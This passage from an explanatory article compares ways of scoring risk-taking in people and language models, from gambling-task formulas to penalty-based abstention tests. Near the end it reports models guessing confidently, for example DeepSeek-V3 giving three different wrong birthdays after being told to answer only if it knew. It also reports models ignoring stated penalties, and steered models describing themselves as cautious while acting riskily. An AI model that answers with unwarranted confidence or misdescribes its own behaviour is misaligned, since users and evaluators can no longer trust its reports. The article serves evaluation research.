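| Growth-optimal, limited to the menu | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Timid | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 10% | 4.0 |

The second bettor's score is (160 + 60 − 40 − 40) ÷ 50 = 2.8. The third bettor has the same aim but scores 2.0, only because the standard menu doesn't offer bets of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. That makes 2.0 the fairer comparison for people who play the standard version. The flat bettor scores zero, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 would score roughly zero.

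The timid bettor gets the highest score in the table despite matching its bets poorly to the odds. It places the smallest possible bet at three of the four ratios, even though its chance of winning rises from 60% to 80% across them. At 9:1 it stakes 25%, less than a third of the growth-optimal bet. Its score is high because its small rise of 20 points is divided by a mean bet of only 10%.

Dividing by the mean bet also lowers the scores of bold bettors. A bettor who stakes 75%, 75%, 95% and 95% has a numerator of 60, compared with the timid bettor's 40, but scores only 0.7 because its mean bet is 85%.

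Dividing by the mean gives two players the same score if they respond to the odds in the same way but one always stakes half as much. Bets of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% therefore also score 2.8. This helps an evaluator who wants to set aside a player's general caution. The division works badly when the mean bet is close to the minimum, because the step from 5% to 25% is a fivefold increase.

A higher score is also not necessarily better. The highest score the menu allows is about 6.5, which a player gets by staking 95% at 9:1 and 5% at every other ratio. The best menu bets for the more cautious utility function in the previous section (5%, 25%, 25% and 50%) score 3.4, compared with 2.0 for growth-optimal bets and zero for bets that maximise expected value. Ranking agents by risk adjustment therefore rewards some kinds of caution, even if nobody has chosen caution as the goal.

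Some versions of the task also use a different formula. Dumitru, Rocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, used an adapted task with a pie chart instead of boxes, chips instead of percentage bets, separate conditions for winning and losing, and some rounds at 50:50. Their formula gives the bets at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% weights of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If the growth-optimal bettor in the table staked 5% at 50:50, it would score 4.6 by this formula instead of 2.8. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, although they have the same name.

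### Using a regression instead

A better approach is to fit a straight line to the stakes, with the probability of winning on the horizontal axis, and report three numbers. The *slope* is how fast the stake rises with the probability. The *level* is the stake on the fitted line at a probability of 75%, the middle of the range. The *scatter* is the typical distance between individual stakes and the line.

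If every ratio appears equally often, the slope is

3B₉ + B₈ − B₇ − 3B₆,

in percentage points of stake per unit of probability. This looks much like the top line of the risk adjustment formula, but there is no division by the mean. The growth-optimal slope is 200, or 20 points for each extra box of the majority colour. On the five-bet menu it is 150. The flat bettor's slope is 0, the timid bettor's is 60 and the bold bettor's is 80, so the timid bettor no longer comes out on top.

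The level then tells apart agents that the slope cannot, such as one that always stakes 95% and one that always stakes 5%.

Scatter matters because two agents can have the same average stake at every ratio but very different results. For example, at 7:3, one agent might always stake 40%, while another averages 40% by staking 5% half the time and 75% the other half. The first agent's points typically grow by about 8.6% a round, while the second agent's barely change because the losses from its large bets cancel the gains from its small ones. Risk adjustment is computed from averages, so it does not reflect this difference.

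The regression also tells the evaluator how many trials the test needs. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the probabilities from their mean. Suppose there are 64 trials, 16 at each ratio, and a scatter of 25 points. The probabilities lie 0.15 or 0.05 from their mean of 0.75, so the sum is

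16 × (0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.8,

and the standard error is 25 ÷ √0.8, or about 28 points per unit of probability.

With a standard error of 28, a growth-optimal slope of 200 is easy to distinguish from zero but harder to distinguish from 150, which is less than two standard errors away. Comparing two agents is harder still because both slopes are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is about 40. Quadrupling the number of trials to 256 would halve these errors. A short test is enough to show whether an agent responds to the odds at all, but ranking several agents that do respond takes a much longer one.

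The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but a player might bet less after a loss or more when trying to win points back. The evaluator can check for this by adding the previous result and the current points total to the regression. Reporting the average stake at each ratio would also help, because a straight line doesn't show that the timid bettor responds only at 9:1.

### How people bet

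In the 1999 study, the drug users and healthy volunteers together (57 people) staked an average of 45% at 6:4, 57% at 7:3, 71% at 8:2 and 79% at 9:1. These averages give a risk adjustment of 1.3 and a slope of 116, a little over half the growth-optimal slope of 200. The slope is low almost entirely because they bet too much at poor odds. Their 79% stake at 9:1 is close to growth-optimal, but a player who staked 45% at 6:4 every time would typically lose about 1.6% of their points a round. Participants in Li and colleagues' study staked far less at 6:4.

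In *Are neural and behavioural measures of cognitive control associated with adaptive and maladaptive risk-taking*, Hunter, Skippen and colleagues (2026) tested 73 Australians aged 15 to 35. The participants' mean risk adjustment was 1.68, with a standard deviation of 0.99, and individual scores ran from −1.32 to 3.87. So most participants bet more at better odds, but at least one bet less. When the same people took the test again, about 29 months later on average, the mean was 1.88, but the increase was not statistically significant.

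Hunter and colleagues treated a high risk adjustment score as a sign of considered decision-making. They expected it to go with better cognitive control, which they measured by how well people switched between simple tasks. The time people lost when switching did not predict their risk adjustment, and people with a stronger brain response when preparing to switch had slightly lower scores. The link with lower scores could be due to chance in a small sample, but these results don't support the idea that a higher score is always better.

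A much larger study, *Exploring decision-making performance in young adults with mental health disorders* (Effah, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024), compared people with and without mental health conditions. It tested 572 Americans aged 18 to 29 who had gambled at least five times in the past year. Nearly all of the 20 conditions studied were associated with at least slightly worse results for risk adjustment, decision quality and overall bet size. Half of the conditions were associated with a moderate or large reduction in risk adjustment (at least half a standard deviation). Gambling disorder had a moderate association with all three scores, and binge eating disorder had a large one.

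The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others, since 92 participants had gambling disorder but only seven had binge eating disorder. With seven people, a measured difference has a margin of error of about 0.75 standard deviations either way, so a "large" difference of 0.8 might really be close to zero. Effah and colleagues did not run significance tests, and they counted people with several conditions in the results for each one. The broad pattern is more believable than the ranking of the conditions.

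A low risk adjustment score has two opposite explanations. Someone with depression might bet low whatever the odds, and someone with a gambling problem might bet high. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but the betting level estimated by a regression would.

### Brain injury, drugs and stress

The clinical results from the 1999 study are useful because they show some of the abilities failing separately.

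| Group | People | Decision quality | Average bet | Time to choose a colour | Raised bets with the odds as much as controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 26 | 95% | 63% | 2.7 s | – |
| Amphetamine users | 18 | 85% | 58% | 3.7 s | Yes |
| Opiate users | 13 | 92% | 67% | 3.8 s | Yes |
| Orbital prefrontal damage | 10 | 85% | 48% | 4.2 s | No |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 97% | 58% | 2.8 s | No |

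The amphetamine users picked the less likely colour more often than the controls did, but when they picked the likelier one they adjusted their bets normally. Patients with frontal damage outside the orbital region chose colours normally but raised their bets less as the odds improved. So neither ability guarantees the other, at least in people. "Yes" in the last column means only that Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference, and with groups of 13 or 18 people they could easily have missed a real one.

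Later work on brain injury only partly fits this. Cambridge Cognition describes a 2008 study in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the orbital one, bet more than healthy people whatever the odds. Patients with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, made riskier bets only when the odds were poor, and went bankrupt more often. According to *Multiple Sclerosis Decreases Explicit Counterfactual Processing and Risk Taking in Decision Making*, the ventromedial patients chose the right colour about as well as controls.

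In regression terms, the first group had a high level and the second a shallow slope. But the orbital patients in 1999 had bet less than the controls, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the ventromedial patients. The two studies had different patients, and lesions vary from person to person. *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (Studer, Manes and colleagues, 2013) tested 13 ventromedial patients, 13 patients with damage further back in the brain, and 22 healthy volunteers on a related roulette task. Both patient groups had trouble adjusting their bets. These results seem to show that brain damage can impair betting without impairing the choice of colour, but they are weaker evidence for assigning the level and the slope to particular regions.

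Short-term stress can also lower risk adjustment. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 57 young men to a stress group or a control group. Those in the stress group held a hand in ice-cold water and sang aloud while an experimenter watched and filmed them. The stress group then adjusted its bets to the odds less than the control group did. A low score may therefore reflect the conditions of the test as well as the person who took it.

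### The cumulative model

A player who stakes only 25% of their points at 9:1 odds might hate losing points, be too impatient to wait for a bigger bet, or be choosing almost at random. The ordinary scores mix these causes. Romeu, Haines and colleagues (2019) developed a mathematical model of the task to separate them, and argue in *A computational model of the Cambridge gambling task* that the usual analysis can give weak and hard-to-interpret measures.

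Their *cumulative model* gives every colour and every bet an expected utility, roughly how attractive the option looks to the player. Options with higher utility have a higher probability of being the player's choice. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that best account for the player's choices, round by round. Todesco and colleagues describe its four main parameters:

- *Probability distortion* governs the choice of colour. At a value of 1, the player's choices follow the proportions on the screen, and at higher values the player backs the majority colour more reliably. Despite the name, a higher value means better choices.
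- *Loss sensitivity* is the weight of losses relative to gains. At 1 they count equally, and above 1 losses count for more, which leads to smaller bets.
- *Delayed reward discounting* is how quickly a bet loses its appeal while the player waits for it.
- *Choice consistency* is how closely the player's choices follow the utilities in the model. A low value means that the choices are partly random.

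A fifth parameter allows for a simple preference for red or blue.

For the player who stakes 25% at 9:1, the model separates these causes by comparing bets across trials. If the cause is loss sensitivity, the bet should be about 25% in both orders. If it is impatience, the bet should be much larger in the descending order, where the large bets come first. If it is inconsistency, the player's bets at the same ratio should vary.

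Todesco and colleagues applied the model to 50 psychiatric inpatients with substance use disorders and 50 controls. The ordinary scores showed no difference in risk taking or decision quality, but the model showed that the patients had lower loss sensitivity, lower probability distortion and steeper discounting of delayed rewards. Loss sensitivity fell further in the 24 patients who took the test again after six months of treatment, which is the opposite of what one might expect from successful treatment. This result is weak because the study tested nine scores and the p-value was 0.039. The ordinary decision quality score was still useful, because poor decision quality predicted which patients would drop out of treatment, as did low choice consistency.

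In tests of AI agents, the model is more useful for diagnosis than as the main result. No single parameter measures odds sensitivity, because several of them together determine how far the stake rises with the odds. An evaluator therefore still needs the slope. The discounting parameter also has no clear meaning if the agent sees all the bets at once.

### How stable the scores are

A person who takes the test twice should get similar scores. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if differences between people account for all of the variation in scores and 0 if they account for none of it. *EMOTICOM*, a study of a battery of psychological tests in 200 people, found a value of 0.75 for risk adjustment in both the winning and the losing conditions of the adapted task. That is fairly good, and higher than the values for most of the other tests in the battery. But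 this result is for the version with chips and 50:50 rounds, and may not hold for the original.

Hunter and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how stable scores on the original task are over a longer period. People who scored one point above the average the first time scored only about half a point above it 29 months later. Some of that difference may be real change, since many participants were teenagers or in their early twenties, and the rest is measurement error. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a person will bet two years later.

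Model parameters might be more stable than ordinary scores. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found that they were in a different gambling task, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for risk aversion. That task adjusted its offers to each participant, which may have made the parameters more stable, and the result is not direct evidence about the cumulative model.

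These figures do not apply to AI agents. An intraclass correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another, and a handful of language models may differ far more or far less than 200 people do. To measure an agent's stability, an evaluator has to give it the whole test several times and compare the slopes.

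## Tasks in which the odds are hidden, and whether tasks agree

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player knows the odds. Two other well-known psychological tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, hide them. The Columbia Card Task is very similar to the balloon task except that the player knows the odds, which makes it a useful comparison.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to study patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The player starts with a loan of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without knowing at the start how the decks differ. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are large enough that both decks lose money over time. Penalties are rarer in B and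 D than in A and C.

Suppose that each card in deck B pays $100, but one in ten also carries a penalty of $1,250. The deck then loses an average of 0.1 × 1,250 − 100 = $25 a card. If deck D pays $50 a card and has a penalty of $250 on one card in ten, it gains an average of $25 a card. But a player who draws ten cards at random from deck B has a 35% chance of seeing no penalty. That player would be $1,000 ahead and, on that evidence, could reasonably prefer B.

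Studies usually report the *net score*, the share of cards the player draws from C and D minus the share from A and B. Random choice gives a score of about 0. A player who knew the payoffs would draw only from C and D and score 1, but a player who doesn't know them has to use some draws to learn them. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. In one standard strategy, the player usually draws from the deck with the best average so far and occasionally picks a deck at random. In another, the player adds a bonus to the average of any rarely tried deck, and so keeps trying that deck until there is enough evidence to drop it.

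The net score mostly measures how soon the player finds the better decks. It does not measure odds sensitivity, because the player never sets a stake and the odds never change. Decks C and D also have both the better averages and the smaller penalties, so a high score could come from a player who works out the averages or from one who simply dislikes large losses.

A low score may only mean that the player learns slowly. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, gave 50 healthy people 200 cards instead of the standard 100. Over the first 100 cards, 30% of them scored below 0.10, the usual cut-off for impaired decision-making. Over the second 100, only 16% did, and the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.60. By card 100, when the standard test ends, 46% had not settled on a deck or a pair of decks, and 28% still hadn't by card 200.

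The instructions matter too. Bull and colleagues told players that some decks are worse than others and to avoid the bad ones, a hint that earlier studies had found critical to good performance. Li and colleagues gave a similar hint to both people and models when they ran this task alongside their version of the Cambridge task. Their players therefore knew that some decks were bad and only had to find out which ones.

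Li and colleagues used 80 rounds, replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs, to make models less likely to recognise the task from their training data. All five models had higher net scores than the 120 people. The table shows where each model drew its last ten cards.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% |
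| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% |

Four of the models had almost completely stopped using the bad decks. They had an advantage over the people, because each prompt listed every earlier choice and its result, while the people saw each result on its own page after the round. Many of Bull and colleagues' participants also needed more than 80 rounds. These models learned faster under these conditions, but the people might have caught up with more rounds or a written record.

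The strong preferences between decks C and D are harder to explain, because the two had the same average payoff and neither choice is a mistake. Claude preferred the deck with rarer, larger penalties, and o4-mini the one with smaller, more frequent ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur, although the models evidently don't all respond in the same direction.

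### The Balloon Analogue Risk Task

Lejuez and colleagues published the balloon task in 2002. The player pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump earns a fixed number of points. The player can stop at any time and keep the points. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses all the points from that balloon. The player doesn't know how many pumps a balloon can take.

Suppose the balloon is equally likely to burst at each of 128 pumps. The chance that it survives k pumps is 1 − k/128, so a player who plans to stop after k pumps earns an average of

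k × (1 − k/128) points.

This is highest at k = 64, where the player has an even chance of keeping 64 points and so earns 32 on average. Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. After k safe pumps, the chance of a burst on the next one is 1/(128 − k). That pump would add one point or lose k points, so it is worth making as long as

(127 − k) × 1 > 1 × k,

which holds up to and including the 64th pump. The risk of each pump rises as the player goes on, and so does the amount at stake.

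The average changes little near the peak. Stopping at 50 earns an average of 30.5 points, or 95% of the maximum, while stopping at 30 earns 23.0, or 72%. As with bets, a player's score should therefore reflect how many fewer points their plan earns on average than the best plan.

People who play this task may stop early for several reasons. One is caution. A player who values points by their square root, so that 64 points are worth only twice as much as 16, should stop at about 43 pumps. Another is a wrong belief about the balloon. A player who thinks it can take at most 64 pumps should stop at 32, even if risk-neutral. A third is slow learning, which caution makes worse because a player who always stops at 30 never sees what happens later. Over ten balloons, that player should expect two or three bursts if the limit is 128 and four or five if it is 64, so it takes many balloons to tell the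 two limits apart.

The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. It underestimates how many pumps players plan on average if they vary their plans, because balloons with riskier plans burst more often and are left out. Suppose someone plans 32 pumps on half the balloons and 96 on the other half, an average of 64. Three quarters of the first group survive and one quarter of the second, so the score is 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 96 = 48.

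*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the task to 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. It used three types of balloon, with a 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128 chance of bursting on the first pump. If each type works like the example above, the best stopping points are 4, 16 and 64 pumps. Comparing a player's pumps across the three types would therefore measure odds sensitivity, once the player has learned the odds for each type.

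The models did not get that far. They either never pumped or always pumped. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but earned the same number of points, because a player earns nothing by never pumping or by pumping until every balloon bursts.

The usual score can't be calculated for a model that bursts every balloon, so Coda-Forno and colleagues counted all attempted pumps instead. This count can mislead too. On the 128-pump balloon, a player who always pumps until it bursts averages 64.5 attempts, which looks close to the ideal of 64. A player who plans to stop at 64 averages only about 48, because half of the balloons burst early. An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking the agent to commit to a number of pumps before each balloon and scoring that number.

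These 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. The models had to choose each action in a single token (a word or part of a word), without reasoning first. The prompt also asked them to collect as many points as possible "without popping the balloon", which could make stopping early seem like the goal. A current model that can reason before answering might do much better, but we cannot tell from these results.

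### The Columbia Card Task

Figner and colleagues published the Columbia Card Task in 2009. The player makes much the same decision as in the balloon task, but with known odds. The player sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards, how many points each of the others adds, and how many points a loss card subtracts. The player turns over cards one at a time and can stop whenever they like, but a loss card ends the round.

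The score is the number of cards the player turns over. In one version, the player chooses this number in advance, so the player's plan is always recorded, unlike in the balloon task.

To find the best stopping point, let L be the number of loss cards and c the number of safe cards already turned over. For a player who maximises expected value, another card is worth turning over as long as

(32 − L − c) × gain > L × loss.

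With a gain of 30 points and a loss of 250, the player should turn over 23 cards if there is one loss card, 14 if there are two, and 4 if there are three. Someone who always turns over 14 cards chooses correctly when there are two loss cards but isn't responding to the odds. The evaluator can also change the gain or the loss while keeping the number of loss cards the same, which separates sensitivity to payoffs from sensitivity to probabilities.

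### Separating slow learning from caution

An evaluator can add a similar known-odds condition to any task that hides the odds. In the balloon task, the agent first plays without knowing the odds. Then, in a separate session, the evaluator tells it before play that each of the 128 burst points is equally likely. The agent now has nothing left to learn about the odds, so wrong beliefs and slow learning should no longer affect its choices.

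The planned number of pumps might look like this for three agents that all stop too early to maximise their points.

| Reason for stopping early | First balloons, hidden odds | Last balloons, hidden odds | Known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief that experience corrects | 32 | about 64 | 64 |
| Wrong belief and slow learning | 32 | about 32 | 64 |
| Caution alone | 43 | 43 | 43 |

An agent can have more than one of these problems. If it stops at 25 pumps with hidden odds and at 43 with known odds, its beliefs about the odds explain 18 pumps of the shortfall, and the other 21 remain. Those 21 may reflect caution, or the agent may have failed to work out the best stopping point. The evaluator can check by giving it the average points for each stopping point. If it still chooses 43, caution is the more likely explanation.

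The same method works for the Iowa task. If an agent chooses badly until it sees each deck's payoffs and then switches to decks C and D, its problem was learning the payoffs. If it keeps drawing from A and B, it may be favoring their larger immediate gains. The hidden-odds session should come first, or at least run in a fresh conversation, so that the agent can't reuse odds it has already seen.

Comparing Li and colleagues' Iowa and Cambridge results is a weaker way to do this, because the two tasks differ in much more than whether the player knows the odds. The player chooses a deck in the Iowa task and places a bet in the Cambridge task.

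### Raising the cost of a poker hand

Poker also hides some of the odds. Players see their own cards but have to estimate how those compare with everyone else's. In the poker experiment by Rong and colleagues, the big blind was 10, 50, 100 or 200 chips, and each of the six models played 30 runs of 100 hands at each level.

Rong and colleagues then fitted straight lines to two measures: the share of hands a model chose to enter, and the share in which it raised the bet before any shared cards appeared. They call the slopes of these lines *risk-adaptation slopes*. The table gives the average change in percentage points from one level to the next.

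| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Five of the six models clearly became more careful, though in different ways. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. The same slope can also be a larger relative change for a model that starts lower. Qwen and GPT-5.4 both reduced the share of hands they entered by about 7 percentage points over the three steps, but Qwen started at only about 20% and GPT-5.4 at about 45%, so Qwen cut a much larger share of its play.

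In a second experiment, the blind stayed at 10 chips and one player had a stack of 500 or 100 chips instead of 1,000. Most models again entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with the smallest stack, and Gemini hardly changed.

These results show that most of the models respond to the size of the blinds, but not whether they respond well. The study does not compare the slopes with those of a strong player, and a steeper fall is not obviously better. The blinds are the first chips in the pot, so raising them increases both the amount a player can win and the amount needed to enter a hand. Players also lose more chips by folding repeatedly. If the small blind is half the big blind, six players who fold equally often each put in an average of 2.5 chips a hand at the lowest level and 50 at the highest. A good player with a small stack might therefore have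 to take some risks that it could decline with a larger stack.

The prompt told the models to consider their position, the pot odds and the stacks, but it didn't specify what to maximise. When the six models played one another at the lowest blind, GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and Gemini 8%. These win rates don't show which model played better, because a model can win many small pots and still lose chips overall.

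### Whether an agent has one attitude to risk

An agent's attitude to risk may differ between tasks, in which case an evaluator couldn't use one task to predict how the agent would behave in another. Li and colleagues found an early reason to suspect this when they fitted a mathematical model to the choices in each task. Of the five language models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reacted most strongly to losses in the Iowa task but had the strongest taste for risk in the Cambridge task. The parameters come from different formulas and aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator who saw only the Iowa results would describe these two models in the opposite way to one who saw only the Cambridge results.

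Sun and colleagues tested the question more directly with their drone, triage and investment tasks. They ran newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, through 100 trials per task. The risk ratings ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the models' actions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. They based the categories on the balance between correcting course and moving forward in the drone task, the urgency assigned to a patient in the triage task, and the share of money in the most volatile asset in the investment task.

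All the models except Grok 4 ranked in the same order of risk attitude on all three tasks. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 1 without Grok 4 but is about 0.62 with all six models. Leaving out the one model that does not fit makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Still, if the rankings were random, the probability that any five of the six models would rank in the same order on all three tasks is at most about 1 in 2,400.

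However, the models may keep a similar order across tasks because of how they rate risk, rather than how willing they are to take it. Sun and colleagues compare models at the same self-rated level of risk. Suppose two models always act identically, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous. At a rating of 60, the model with the higher ratings is acting in a situation the other would rate at 40, so it seems bolder. A model that habitually gives high ratings would therefore look bold in all three tasks. Comparing the models' actions at the same objective level of risk would help rule this out.

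The models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed from task to task, but some of that change may come from the statistical method. The researchers used logistic regression, whose slope becomes very large and hard to estimate when a model almost always takes the same action at the same rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same action in at least 99% of repeated trials.

Asking an agent how much risk it takes would take less work than testing it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, examined whether a model's answers about risk and its behaviour come from the same internal source. They gave four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters two questionnaires and two behavioural tasks, the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task.

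Their method, *activation steering*, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. To find a pattern for risk-taking, researchers can compare the model's activity as it processes descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person. If a single disposition governs both the model's self-reports and its behavior, adding the pattern should change both.

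The effects usually didn't carry over between questionnaires and behaviour. Patterns that came from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk had a clear effect (one much larger than random patterns produce) on the questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but had no clear effect on behaviour in any of 40 tests. Patterns that came from the model's own choices in a task had a clear effect on behaviour in all 16 tests and only a weak effect on the questionnaires.

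Patterns based on instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task often changed both how a model described itself and how it behaved, so they seemed at first to be an exception. But much of their effect on behaviour came from simpler cues, such as a tendency to choose larger numbers, and only 32% of it remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues. By combining patterns, they could even make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

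The experiment also provides evidence about whether tasks agree. A pattern taken from a model's choices in one of the two tasks kept only 7% of its effect on behaviour in the other. This is surprising because pumping a balloon and turning over cards are similar decisions. However, the models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the study shows only that researchers can change the two behaviours separately. The behaviours may still be related in ordinary use.

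People's results on different tasks don't agree well either. Frey and colleagues found in 2017 that behavioural measures of risk-taking correlate only weakly with one another. Kocielnik and colleagues note that a general factor explains only part of the variation in people's risk-taking. Earlier work found that people who pump more in the balloon task report more risky behaviour in daily life, so the task has some meaning, but it is a poor substitute for measuring other kinds of risk-taking.

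Noise explains some of the weak agreement between tasks when people take them. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, where 1 would mean no measurement error, the expected correlation between their scores is at most 0.5, even if both measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.2 would then correspond to 0.4 without the noise. An evaluator can reduce this problem for AI agents by running each task hundreds of times, which is hardly possible with people. If an agent's results still disagree across tasks, it probably handles the tasks differently.

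### What a score on one task supports

A good score on one task shows that an agent can match its risks to the odds in that setting. A poor score shows that it failed to do so there, if the task had a clear objective and the evaluator has ruled out slow learning. Neither score supports a general label such as "cautious" or "risk-sensitive".

Suppose an agent playing for the highest total score plans an average of 40 pumps when the odds are hidden and 62 when it knows them. The evaluator can reasonably conclude that the agent underestimates how long these balloons last, but chooses nearly the best stopping point when it knows the odds. This result is only weak evidence of whether the agent would check a file before deleting it.

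To support a broader claim, an evaluator needs to test the agent on several tasks, including some that resemble its actual work, and should report the result for each. For example, as the odds improve, an agent might raise its stakes by 90% of the ideal amount in one task, 85% in a second and 20% in a third. The average of 65% doesn't describe its behavior in any of the tasks, and the 20% matters most if the third task is closest to the agent's job.

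## Tests that put a price on wrong answers

An evaluator can turn any set of questions with known answers into a test of risk-taking. The agent earns points for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one, and may decline to answer. The evaluator then changes the point values and asks the same questions again. Each answer is a bet, and the odds are the agent's own chance of being right. The agent isn't told these odds and can't learn them by sampling, as it can in the Iowa task, so it has to judge how well it knows the answer.

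Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because developers optimise them for tests like these. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

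Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

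Their remedy is the *open rubric*, a scoring rule written into the prompt. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. The rule can set a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0, the agent should answer when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold is the same if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores 0.75. The second scale is the first multiplied by 0.25 and raised by 0.75, so both rank the same answers in the same order, though the wording may still change how a model behaves.

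Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a drawback, because real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A test with unstated penalties could instead measure whether a model can work out how serious an error would be.

### Scoring one question at three prices

Suppose two agents are each 70% sure of their answer to a question. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The evaluator asks each agent the question in three separate conversations, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The table shows the action threshold at each penalty and what each agent chooses.

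| Penalty | Threshold | Expected points from answering | Best choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | Answer | Answers | Answers |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 | Abstain | Answers | Abstains |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | Abstain | Abstains | Answers |

Four measures describe these choices:

- *Abstention rate* is the share of questions the agent declines at each penalty. It should not fall as the penalty rises.
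- *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that match the best choice, given the agent's own stated confidence. Both agents score two out of three.
- *Normalised regret* is the expected number of points the agent gives up by choosing wrongly, divided by one plus the penalty. Agent A's mistake costs 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 and Agent B's costs 2.0 ÷ 10 = 0.2. These figures are also the distances between the agent's confidence and the threshold.
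- *Monotonicity* means that the agent never answers a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one. Agent A passes and Agent B fails.

Policy consistency and normalised regret come from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which uses them in a test called RiskEval. Both are calculated from the agent's stated confidence, without checking whether that confidence is accurate. An agent that claims to be 99% sure of everything and always answers has perfect consistency and no regret at any penalty up to 99, even if half its answers are wrong. The evaluator should therefore also report the points the agent actually earned and compare them with the zero it would get by always abstaining.

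Checking monotonicity doesn't require the agent to state its confidence, because no probability can justify Agent B's pattern if the agent's belief about its answer stays fixed. But an agent that declines every question or answers every question also passes the check.

### Studies in which the price hardly mattered

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions from three tests. The hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt stated the points for right, wrong and refused answers and told the model to score as high as possible. In one condition, right answers and refusals both scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

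The models did much better without a question to answer. In a pure gamble with the same payoffs, where they could pick one of four options at random or refuse, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models can reason about expected value but struggle to combine this with answering a question and judging their confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because with these payoffs refusing was at least as good as answering whatever their chance of being right, so they didn't need to judge their confidence. They may have a strong habit of answering when a prompt contains a question.

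Telling the models about less extreme penalties made little difference either. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o averaged −3.3 points per GPQA question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and −3.2 when it did. The models also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty, so a guess could only help.

RiskEval used newer models and penalties of up to 100. Its hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in many fields. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but raising the penalty barely changed how often the models declined to answer these questions. For penalties of 10 and above, the ten models' decisions matched their own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding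 whether to answer made almost no difference.

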